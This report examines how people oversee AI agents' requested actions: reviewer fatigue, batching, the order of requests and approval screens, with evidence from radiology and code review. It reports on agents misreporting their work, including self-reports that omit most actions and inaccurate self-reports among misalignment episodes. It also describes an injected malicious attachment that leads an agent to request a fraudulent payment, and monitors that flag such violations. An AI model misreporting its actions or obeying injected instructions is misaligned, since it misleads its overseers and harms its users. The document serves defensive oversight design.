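Reviewers of agent actions may have less room to raise their threshold than the English readers had. Suppose the reviewers in the running example require stronger evidence before denying an action, and their false denials fall from 5% to 3.5%, the same 30% drop as in the English recalls. With d′ still at 2.17, their catch rate falls from 70% to 64%. Over a full day, they would wrongly deny about 15 fewer harmless actions and miss one more harmful one.

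### Large items

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. The figure comes from a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, finished in 2006 and summarised on CMCrossroads. Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco used, analysed the data. Its book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* also mentions an older limit of 250 lines, from Michael Fagan's work on formal inspections at IBM in 1976.

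Smart Bear counted the defects that reviewers found per thousand lines, and this rate dropped sharply in changes of more than 200 lines. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study couldn't measure what share of them reviewers caught. If reviewers found two defects in every change regardless of length, the rate would be 20 per thousand lines for a 100-line change and 2 for a 1,000-line change. Long changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for example when a programmer renames something throughout a project.

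The related advice to stop after an hour has weaker support. Smart Bear got it by dividing its limit of 400 lines by its recommended speed of 400 lines an hour, then appealed to general knowledge about concentration. Conley complains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the whole chapter reads like a sales pitch. People could still plausibly lose track in a long change, but a company shouldn't treat 400 lines as a measured limit.

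Keeping the size of changes steady does not guarantee steady review either. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. The median size of the changes stayed flat over the seven months, but between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

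Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. However, the agents were updated during 2025, and the researchers didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. The drop in comments doesn't show whether habituation is the cause, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a growing backlog than slower reading.

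Line counts are an even worse guide to an agent's actions than to its code, because a short command, such as "python3 setup.py" in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), can run a script of any length. A sensible unit for review is therefore a change with one purpose and one set of effects, even if it takes 600 lines. An agent that has fixed a bug and also changed who can log in should submit these as two changes.

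### Several actions with one click

Approving actions in groups saves time, but every action in a group gets the same decision. Suppose the company randomly splits its 1,000 daily requests into 50 groups of 20. If 1.8% of the requests are harmful, about 15 groups would contain at least one harmful action. A perfect reviewer who could only allow or deny whole groups would have to deny about 290 harmless actions to stop the 18 harmful ones. Real reviewers would probably not accept that much disruption and would start letting doubtful groups through.

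The agent also learns less from a group denial. If the group contains a newsletter, a refund and a folder deletion, the agent can't tell which one was wrong unless the reviewer explains. A reviewer who approves the group may have judged the first two without considering the deletion.

Approving a batch with one click sacrifices much less scrutiny when a single fact makes every action in it right or wrong. If an agent wants to rename 200 photographs by date, the reviewer only has to decide whether the user wants that naming scheme. If it wants to delete 340 files as "drafts", each file needs its own check, because any of them could be a signed contract. If ten of them are contracts, opening ten files at random would reveal at least one only about a quarter of the time. The screen would have to separate out the files that don't look like drafts and let the reviewer take individual files out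 of the batch before approving the rest.

It is reasonable to offer one decision for a group if all of these hold:

- The actions use the same tool for the same purpose, and reach the same recipient or folder.
- The reviewer can see the full list and take items out.
- Somebody can undo the whole group, or its total cost stays below the limit for a single action. Two hundred payments of $5 count as a payment of $1,000.
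- The approval covers only the listed actions, not similar ones later.

Different kinds of actions sometimes belong on one screen because they are dangerous only in combination. In the earlier auditor example, copying invoice rows into a file and sending the file each looked harmless on its own. A reviewer should see those steps together but still be able to allow the copying and deny the sending.

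### Why radiologists hold steady and testers may not

Readers in England reviewed 200 mammograms with little or no loss in performance, while Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts than early on. If both results apply to people who approve agent actions, the first favors long, uninterrupted sessions and the second favors frequent breaks.

The testers may not have got worse, because the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose half of them read carefully and would catch 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half skim and would catch 5%. Early in the session, the average would be 17%. If only the skimmers get through 50 prompts, the late figure would be 5%, even though no tester's catch rate has changed. The English analysis dealt with this problem by comparing early and late decisions within sittings of the same length. Anthropic's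 announcement reports no such comparison.

The fall from 17% to 5%, if real, is too large to be the same threshold shift that radiologists show. If discriminability stayed constant, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.7 standard deviations to produce that fall. Radiologists' threshold in Norway rose by 0.16 standard deviations over 190 mammograms.

Review was the radiologists' main job, whereas the prompts interrupted testers who were trying to finish coding work. People seem to catch more when approving is the whole task. Wauters (2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*) wrote a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over about 40,000 plays, the average player caught two thirds of the threats, compared with 13.6% for the testers. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, the players knew what to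 look for, and some caught every threat only by also blocking most of the safe commands.

A survey of 203 coding agent users, reported in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), comes closer to comparing the same people in two roles. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. They probably see the code as their work and the approval prompts as an obstacle to it. However, people's reports of their own care are not very reliable.

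Self-pacing explains part of the older evidence. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished, whereas a radar blip disappears. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study in which 22 screeners who set their own pace showed little decline at low and medium workloads, but did decline when bags came quickly. An approval prompt also stays on the screen, so the testers had much the same freedom as radiologists. They may still have felt hurried, since their coding could not continue until they answered.

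Even experts can miss more as a session goes on. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (2014), Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues reanalysed six experiments in which qualified readers worked through test images. The share of abnormal images they caught fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans, which scrolled at a fixed speed. There was no reliable fall in shorter sessions of 27 or 50 mammograms.

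Those readers' decisions affected no patients, and Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake either, so stakes are a plausible explanation. But the experiments also used different kinds of images from the English study, and far more of them were abnormal, so the effect of stakes can't be isolated. The reviewers of open-source code worked on real projects and still became more lenient over the months, although their leniency may have been justified.

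The most likely explanation is that people stay careful for longer when reviewing is their job, they control the pace and a miss matters to them. Dedicated reviewers of agent requests have the job and control the pace, while a programmer halfway through another task may only have a stake in the outcome. The testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session, so the late drop matters less than it seems. Frequent breaks might at best have kept the miss rate at 83%.

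### Choosing a sitting length by measurement

A company with dedicated reviewers can start by letting them work for up to two hours at a time and take a break whenever they like. In the airport study, screeners who chose when to take breaks and could work for up to 60 minutes caught as many simulated threats as those on the usual 20-minute rota, and felt more engaged.

The company should then use the seeded test cases to check whether two hours is too long. It should scatter them at random through each sitting and compare each reviewer's catch rate in the first 30 requests with the same reviewer's rate after the 90th, about an hour in, using only sittings that went past the 90th. It also has to check the denials of ordinary requests to see how the false denial rate changes.

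| Late in the sitting | Probable reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Catches steady, false denials down | The reviewer has warmed up | Leave the sitting alone |
| Catches down, false denials down | The threshold has risen | Add a break if the extra misses cost more than the avoided denials |
| Catches down, false denials steady or up | The reviewer tells harmful from harmless less well | End sittings before the fall begins |
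| Catches low from the start | Something other than time | Change the screen or send fewer requests |

The earlier example gives rough dollar figures for the second row. The higher threshold saves $120 a day by avoiding 15 false denials at $8 each, but it lets through about 1.1 more harmful actions. A break that restores the old threshold is worthwhile if an average harmful action costs more than about $110, plus a share of the reviewer's time.

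To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, the company needs about 350 early test cases and 350 late ones. If all 20 of its daily test cases are either early or late, collecting them takes seven weeks. Detecting a fall to 50% with the same probability would take about nine working days. A company that can't wait seven weeks should at least check for the larger fall before it sets a limit.

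Breaks within a day won't prevent a slow drift over months like the one Yu and colleagues observed. They recommend spreading reviews of agents' code across people so that no one does too many. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly suggests moving people between tasks and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. A fall in disagreement could also mean the agent has improved, so the company should compare it with the catch rate on new test cases.

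None of this works well for a user who approves a few dozen prompts while doing something else, because there are too few decisions to measure and no dedicated session to shorten. It is better to change the number of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats each request as using up some of a reviewer's attention, and shows that sending every request to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than sending only some of them.

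## Arranging the items within a batch

The order of requests within a batch may affect what the reviewer notices. Attention can flag towards the end of a list, and people judge each request in the light of the ones before it. Order has little effect on waiting time, which was the earlier reason for considering it. In a batch of ten, at 40 seconds per request, moving a request from first place to last delays it by only six minutes.

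### First and last place

Code review tools such as GitHub usually list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a change made up of five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug that the participants hadn't been told about. For about half the participants, the researchers swapped these two files.

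In one bug, the code left out level 2 from a 10% discount that the documentation promised to customers at membership levels 2 to 4. Participants found this bug 34 times out of 56 (61%) when its file came first and 18 times out of 50 (36%) when it came last. The study's best-known figure, 64%, is the fall in the odds of finding the bug, which are the number who found it divided by the number who missed it. The odds fell from 1.55 (34 to 22) to 0.56 (18 to 32), while the probability fell by 41%. Some later work confuses the two. For example, *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) states that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file.

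The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge too much for shipping to the UK. Participants found it 52% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, but this difference could easily be chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that programmers recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, while they can find the discount bug only by comparing the code with its documentation. If so, order would matter most for agent requests that a reviewer has to check against the user's instructions. But the difference between the two bugs' position effects could also be chance, so the experiment can't establish that position matters for only one kind of bug.

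Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, but 73% of them said that position had not affected whether they found the discount bug. So a company can't find out whether order matters just by asking its reviewers.

### Position in real projects

Fregnan and colleagues also found that files shown later receive fewer comments in popular open-source projects. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found the same in IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial programming tool. But a file without comments may have nothing wrong with it, so comment counts don't show whether reviewers miss more in later files.

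In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for missed bugs by checking whether the next change to each file was a bug fix, using 330,343 changes from 182 projects. It was for 56.7% of files in position 1 and 61.5% of files in position 30. The correlation between position and later fixes was only 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation.

Later fixes are a noisy measure of what reviewers missed. The study counted a change as a fix if its description contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail", but such a change may repair a bug that predates the reviewed change or respond to a new requirement. The study counted more than half of the files as having an escaped bug, which is probably far more than reviewers missed. The rate was above 60% for changes of two or three files, 35.1% for changes of ten, and above 59% for changes of twenty or more. Reviewers'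 attention alone is unlikely to produce that pattern.

The design can't show cause either, because nobody assigned files to positions at random. Alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of file earlier, such as those in a "core" folder before those in a "tests" folder, and only large changes have a 30th file. Rahman and colleagues got similar results for program files alone, but did not adjust for each file's complexity or how often people changed it.

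They also found that each extra file in a change cut the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Ten extra files would cut the odds by 60%, reducing an even chance of a comment to about 29%. Reviewers may be spreading their attention more thinly, but large changes also contain many files that need no comment.

The experiment is therefore better evidence than the project histories that position can affect detection. The histories are consistent with this effect but show little about how often it matters in practice.

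### The orders reviewers choose

In a survey of 1,355 developers, Rahman and colleagues found that 42.4% generally review files in alphabetical order but only 10.2% consider it optimal. About 64% thought that file order had affected, or might have affected, their ability to detect bugs, though most of them were unsure. Among developers who use some other order, 8.4% answered "yes" and 50.6% "maybe". Some complained of writing a comment and then reaching a file that made it irrelevant. Those who defended alphabetical order liked knowing where to find a file. An approval queue would lose that advantage if its order changed while someone was reading.

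*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers commented on files out of alphabetical order in 44.6% of 23,241 code reviews. About a fifth of these reviews went from the largest change to the smallest, and 17.6% began with the files closest to the description of the change. Of the reviews that covered both tests and ordinary code, 29% took all the tests first. No single order fit most of the reviews, and the longer ones matched none of these three orders well.

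Reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on 42.1% of the files, compared with 39.0% for those who followed it. Bouraffa and colleagues saw this as a reason to support other orders. But a reviewer who comments on more files has more chances to break the alphabetical sequence, which could produce the gap by itself.

They also describe two studies that tested the effect of order more directly. In one, 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments when software put the files most likely to need attention first, and were somewhat better at picking out those files. In the other, 93 developers who read the test code first found more of its bugs and no fewer of the bugs in the ordinary code.

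### Sorting mammograms by density

Radiologists often read screening mammograms in batches, usually in an order unrelated to how the images look. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) had 13 radiologists read the same 150 examinations in three orders: at random, from the least dense breasts to the most dense, and with images that a machine-learning system rated as similar next to each other.

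The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. The congress abstract by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) gives an AUC of 0.921 for the random order and 0.934 for the density order, so readers would rank about 13 more pairs correctly in every thousand. Readers caught 81% of cancers in both orders. With the density order, false alarms fell from 14% to 11%, although the researchers do not treat that difference as reliable in their journal article. By the formulas given earlier, d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.1. Reading time fell by 13%, from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds per examination. The machine-learned order did not improve accuracy and was slightly slower than the random one, at 28.4 seconds.

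Gommers and colleagues suggest that visual adaptation is the reason. According to *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Radiological Images*, the visual system constantly adjusts its sensitivity to what a person is looking at. Someone who has just seen several mammograms of similar density may respond less to the background they share, so that a tumour stands out more. Practice may also explain the result, because cancers are harder to see in dense breasts and the density order therefore ran roughly from easy to hard. The researchers recommend testing the reverse order, from most dense to least, which would help to separate the two explanations. They also want a trial in ordinary screening, because half of the examinations in their study showed cancer.

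Visual adaptation probably helps little with text. A wrong account number has the same shape and contrast as a right one, so a reviewer has to read it and know what it should be. Grouping similar requests could still help because the reviewer can keep one rule in mind and compare each request with the last. Nobody seems to have tested this for agent approvals, and the machine-learned order suggests that similarity alone may not be enough.

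### Carry-over from one decision to the next

Grouping similar items can also introduce errors. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, showed 13 radiologists a blurred shape on a mammogram for half a second and asked them to reproduce it. On average, their answers shifted 13% of the way towards the previous shape. This happened only when the two shapes were similar. The effect also faded over time, so a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on each request may be largely free of it. The task was also much simpler than looking for cancer.

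There is evidence from text too. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed judgments by paid online workers to see whether each answer depended on the one before. In the vocabulary of approvals, their model for yes-or-no answers is

log odds of denying = β₀ + β₁ × (denied the previous request) + β₂ × (this request is harmful)

If β₁ is zero, the previous decision makes no difference. If it is positive, a denial makes another denial more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

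When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, they were less likely to answer "true" after a "true" than after a "false". Among the more accurate workers, the odds were about 16% lower. When they judged which of two events happened first, the odds of repeating an answer were 43% lower. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that one outcome makes the other more likely next time. Mathur and colleagues cite evidence of it among loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires.

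The effect reversed when workers rated translations on a scale, with a translation scoring slightly higher after a good one than after a bad one. For conscientious workers, this carry-over shrank by about two thirds between the first and last parts of a set of 100 translations, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

It is unclear how a run of approvals affects the next decision. The gambler's fallacy would make a reviewer more likely to deny the next request, but someone who expects nearly every request to be harmless has little reason to think a denial is due. The decision after a denial may be more prone to error. An agent that has followed malicious instructions may make several harmful requests in a row, and a reviewer who has just denied one may be too ready to believe that the next is harmless.

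Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a different random order, so that the errors cancel out when someone averages the answers. That works for research data but does not help much in an approval queue, where one person usually decides each request, so there are no answers to average.

### Ten requests in four orders

Suppose a reviewer at the company in the running example opens a batch of ten requests. The screen shows each request without the history of its task. The filter has given each one a risk score from 0 to 10.

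| Arrival | Request | Task | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export invoice rows to report.csv | Audit | 2 |
| 2 | Refund $38 to customer A | Support case A | 1 |
| 3 | Save account ending 7731 for Northside Supplies | Invoices | 7 |
| 4 | Refund $42 to customer B | Support case B | 1 |
| 5 | Delete 12 files from the drafts folder | Clean-up | 6 |
| 6 | Pay Harbour Print $310 | Invoices | 4 |
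| 7 | Refund $390 to customer C | Support case C | 5 |
| 8 | Email report.csv to the outside auditor | Audit | 3 |
| 9 | Pay Northside Supplies $4,800, account ending 7731 | Invoices | 8 |
| 10 | Email a colleague the list of deleted files | Clean-up | 0 |

Four of these requests are harmful, far more than a real batch would contain. The account in request 3 came from a malicious email attachment, and request 9 would pay money into it. The customer in request 7 paid $39, so the refund has an extra zero. Request 8 is the email from the earlier auditor example, where the user allowed only totals. The reviewer is more likely to spot the problem in request 7 after seeing the ordinary refunds, in request 8 after seeing the export, and in request 9 after seeing the account change.

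The company could sort the batch by time of arrival or by risk score. It could also group the requests by task or by kind of action, putting the group with the riskiest request first and keeping the requests within each group in order of arrival.

| Order | Sequence | Average place of the harmful requests | Account (3) before payment (9)? | Export (1) before email (8)? | Ordinary refunds (2, 4) before the large one (7)? |
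|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6.75 | Yes, 5 between | Yes, 6 between | Yes, 2 between |
| Risk | 9, 3, 5, 7, 6, 8, 1, 2, 4, 10 | 3.25 | No | No | No |
| Task | 3, 6, 9, 5, 10, 7, 1, 8, 2, 4 | 4.5 | Yes, 1 between | Yes, none between | No |
| Kind of action | 6, 9, 3, 5, 2, 4, 7, 8, 10, 1 | 5 | No | No | Yes, none between |

Sorting the batch by arrival time puts every item after the request that explains it, but the reviewer has to remember the export through four minutes of unrelated decisions. The gap between related items would be longer with more agents working at once.

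Sorting by risk puts harmful requests near the top, where reviewers probably look most carefully. But the reviewer then decides on the payment before learning that the account is new, and on the email before seeing what went into the file. Sorting also sends any harmful request that the filter wrongly scored as safe to the end of a long batch, as happened with the missed collapsed lungs in the Hamburg simulation.

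Grouping by task puts the export directly before the email and the account change close to the payment. It doesn't help the reviewer notice the unusual $390 refund, because each customer's case is a separate task. Grouping by kind of action makes that refund stand out by placing it straight after refunds of $38 and $42, but it separates related actions, so the email sending the file to the auditor appears two places before the export.

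Grouping by task, with the riskiest task first, seems the best default for agents that work in several steps, because some of the most damaging actions look harmless unless the reviewer sees the steps before them. Grouping by kind suits a batch of many separate, similar actions, such as forty refunds. Risk scores are more useful for ranking the groups than for splitting them up. These judgments rest on a made-up example and research on other kinds of review, since no published experiment seems to have compared the four orders for agent requests.

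### Rotating the start and marking what is unopened

If the same kind of task always comes last, the company can start each batch at a different point in the order. It should move whole tasks, so that an export and the email that depends on it stay together. Starting the example batch with the audit gives the order 1, 8, 2, 4, 3, 6, 9, 5, 10, 7.

With one reviewer per request, rotation may only spread the misses more evenly. Having two reviewers start at opposite ends of the list did not increase the number of cancers found in the English mammogram trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. The two readers disagreed about 3.43% of women when their orders differed and 3.48% when they were the same. If each had been catching what the other was too tired to see, they should have disagreed more often when their orders differed. Rotation may still be worth trying where reviewers seem to neglect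 the end of the list.

A simpler remedy is to mark the requests that the reviewer has not opened. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing which files a code reviewer has opened, marked as reviewed, commented on or left untouched. An approval screen could do the same and block approval of a group until the reviewer has opened every request in it. This would catch skipped requests, but a reviewer could still open a request without reading it.

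Reviewers should also be able to change their minds. If the application carries out a task's actions only after the reviewer has finished the whole task, someone who approved the payment and then noticed the new account could go back and deny the payment. In the example, this adds a wait of at most 80 seconds under task order. The wait would be longer under the other orders because related requests are further apart.

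About two thirds of developers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues wanted to choose the file order themselves. The company could let its reviewers switch between arranging requests by task and by kind, as long as the order stays fixed while they work through the list. Bouraffa and colleagues say a tool should explain any order it recommends, because an unexplained one can disorient the reviewer. A short heading such as "Invoices: 3 requests, one large payment" would be enough explanation.

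The company can check for a position effect by placing its seeded test cases at random in the first or last place of a batch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one for the discount bug, from 61% to 36%, it would need about 62 cases in each place. At 20 test cases a day, that would take seven working days.

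## Showing the context a decision needs

Grouping requests by task puts the export of the invoice rows next to the email that sends them, but the reviewer still has to notice that the export makes the email harmful. An approval screen can show this connection. Hossain and colleagues, who devised the auditor example, built such a screen and compared it with three plainer ones.

Violations can be local or cumulative. A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. A cumulative violation depends on what the agent did earlier. Sending report.csv to the auditor is cumulative because the problem lies in how the agent made the file, which a reviewer can't tell from the request.

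### Four screens for the same requests

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, with 20 assigned to each of the four screens. Each participant reviewed two practice requests and then 12 that counted, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 counted decisions. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

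The conventional prompt gave only a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, here called the organised view, contained the same facts as the log but highlighted the steps that mattered and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

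| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | c | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Organised view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

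The workload score comes from a standard six-item questionnaire, and a higher score means more demanding work.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 39 with the log. They fell further, to 29, when the same facts were organised, but the second drop could be chance. After adjusting for differences such as task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised view cut harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Decisions were also about five seconds faster with the organised view, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

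Participants with more context were also more willing to deny requests, as the falling values of c show. If users of the organised view had denied only 8.3% of harmless requests, as users of the conventional prompt did, then with a d′ of 1.77 they would have caught about 65% of the harmful ones. They actually caught 76%, compared with 45% for users of the conventional prompt. So about two thirds of the gain came from better judgment and the rest from denying more requests.

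If the company in the running example moved its 1,000 forwarded requests from the conventional prompt to the organised view, its reviewers would spend about 4.7 more hours a day reading the extra information, at the study's median times. At the study's rates, they would catch 5.5 more of the 18 harmful actions and wrongly deny 57 more harmless ones. With a reviewer's hour at $60 and a false denial at $8, each extra catch would cost about $130, so the organised view makes most sense for actions that could do more damage than that amount. The estimate is rough, because fewer than one in 50 of the company's requests are harmful and its reviewers would have months to get used to the screen.

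The organised view did not help when the harm depended on a link through several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. Harmful approvals in 12-step tasks did fall, from 20 of 60 to 13 of 60, so the length of the task was not the obstacle. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one short statement compresses a long chain too much, and propose a small diagram showing how each file led to the next. With only 30 requests per screen, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

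### Taking the facts from a record

The organised view follows four principles:

- Quote the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer does not judge the action against a vague memory of it.
- Show the exact action, and check it again if it changes after approval.
- State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it.
- Link every claim to the recorded events that support it, and show any gaps in the record.

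In the auditor case, the screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It does not label this a violation. The reviewer compares the effect with the quoted restriction and decides.

This works only if the software knows where the file came from. A recorder outside the agent's control notes each call, with its details and effects, and a tracker keeps a list of ancestors for every file. When the agent reads inputs z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the new file inherits the ancestors of all the inputs:

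ancestors(z′) ⊇ ancestors(z₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestors(zₖ)

The symbol ⊇ means "contains at least". The rule is deliberately cautious. A file containing only a total also has the invoice rows among its ancestors, so the software must check what the agent did with the rows to distinguish a total from a copy.

A monitor then compares the action's effect with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". In a separate test on 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests, the monitor flagged 107 of the harmful ones, marked six as unknown and missed seven. It also flagged five harmless requests. The monitor flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations with the ancestry lists and 48 without them. With part of the record missing, it flagged 51.

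When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, the number of runs in which one agent did something harmful fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 of 120 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them. People would then review only the cases the software can't settle.

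An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a log of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and finds that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions taken. Reports have to be shorter than logs, and the median session had 59 actions, but a reviewer who reads only the report can't tell whether the omitted actions were trivial. Some reports are also false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the misalignment episodes, not of all sessions.

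### Finding errors in a long trace

A full trace contains the evidence a reviewer needs but makes it hard to find. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps that someone would need to see to check the answer. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 counted as evidence. The others were mostly page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

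Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this problem with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, which included the pizza and aquarium tasks, participants found the trace long and repetitive. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it instead, and participants noticed in only three of them. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

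The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text that linked to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
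|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s | 2.08 |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of these differences. Participants were also slowest with the specification, and often went back to the full trace because they had lost track of what the agent had done. They liked the original Magentic-UI trace least, with a mean rank of 3.00, but those asked to rank the four by how well they supported checking ranked it first.

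For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the specification to the trace, so that clicking a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new screen. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the original trace and 230 with the new screen. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, but rejected two correct answers with the original trace and none with the new screen.

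The new screen also made participants more confident when they accepted wrong answers. With the original trace, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new screen, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a likely mistake. This matters in an approval queue, where a doubtful reviewer can look further or ask a colleague. However, the result rests on only 11 wrong acceptances per screen.

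Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with 14 participants. Their system shows the web pages the agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still applied and the evidence highlighted. Correct answers took an average of 130 seconds, compared with 168 on a screen that offered the full trace and source links. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but that difference could easily be chance.

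### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked logical, and they usually were. For example, to find how much an annual pass saves, an agent looks up the prices of the pass and the daily ticket and compares the cost. An agent that misreads a price goes through the same steps, so a flowchart of its run looks the same as a flowchart of a correct run.

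A check is useful only if a bad run would probably fail it. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of an agent's answers are wrong, and its steps look sensible in 95% of the runs with a right answer and 85% of those with a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, seeing sensible steps lowers the chance of a wrong answer only from 25% to 23%. Suppose the reviewer instead opens the ticket page, where the price matches the agent's in 95% of the right runs and 20% of the wrong ones. A match lowers the chance of a wrong answer to under 7%.

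People don't always choose checks that could reveal a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily spotted faults that made the automatic tests fail, but when faulty code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and remained very confident. Many had run generic checks that could not have revealed it.

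An approval screen can run the right check for the reviewer, such as showing the invoice amount next to the payment amount, but it must get both figures from the original records. In the third Magentic-UI study, a requirement got a green tick if the agent's trace described it as complete, even if it wasn't. The researchers designed the ticks this way to imitate a summary that relies on the agent's reasoning, and they suspect that the ticks added to people's false confidence.

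### Earlier images in radiology

Context can also show that something odd is harmless. Radiologists often compare a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones, because a spot that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one.

Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023) reviewed 15 studies in *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?*. The average false alarm rate was 19.9% when radiologists had earlier images and 31.4% without. The average catch rate was 73.3% with earlier images and 75.8% without, which the review treats as no real change. In a later experiment, *Access to prior screening mammograms affects the specificity but not sensitivity* (2024), eight readers judged 72 mammograms with earlier images and again six months later without them. Earlier images cut the risk of a false alarm by 62% and had no reliable effect on misses.

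In one of the reviewed studies, of more than a million American mammograms, radiologists who had a woman's earlier images flagged 78.9% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy women. When they had no earlier images, they flagged 87.4% of cancers and 14.3% of healthy women. By the formulas given earlier, d′ was about 2.3 with the images and 2.2 without, and c was 0.36 and −0.04. So the main difference was that radiologists needed stronger evidence to raise an alarm when they had earlier images. The women may have differed too, since someone without earlier images is more likely to be having her first screening.

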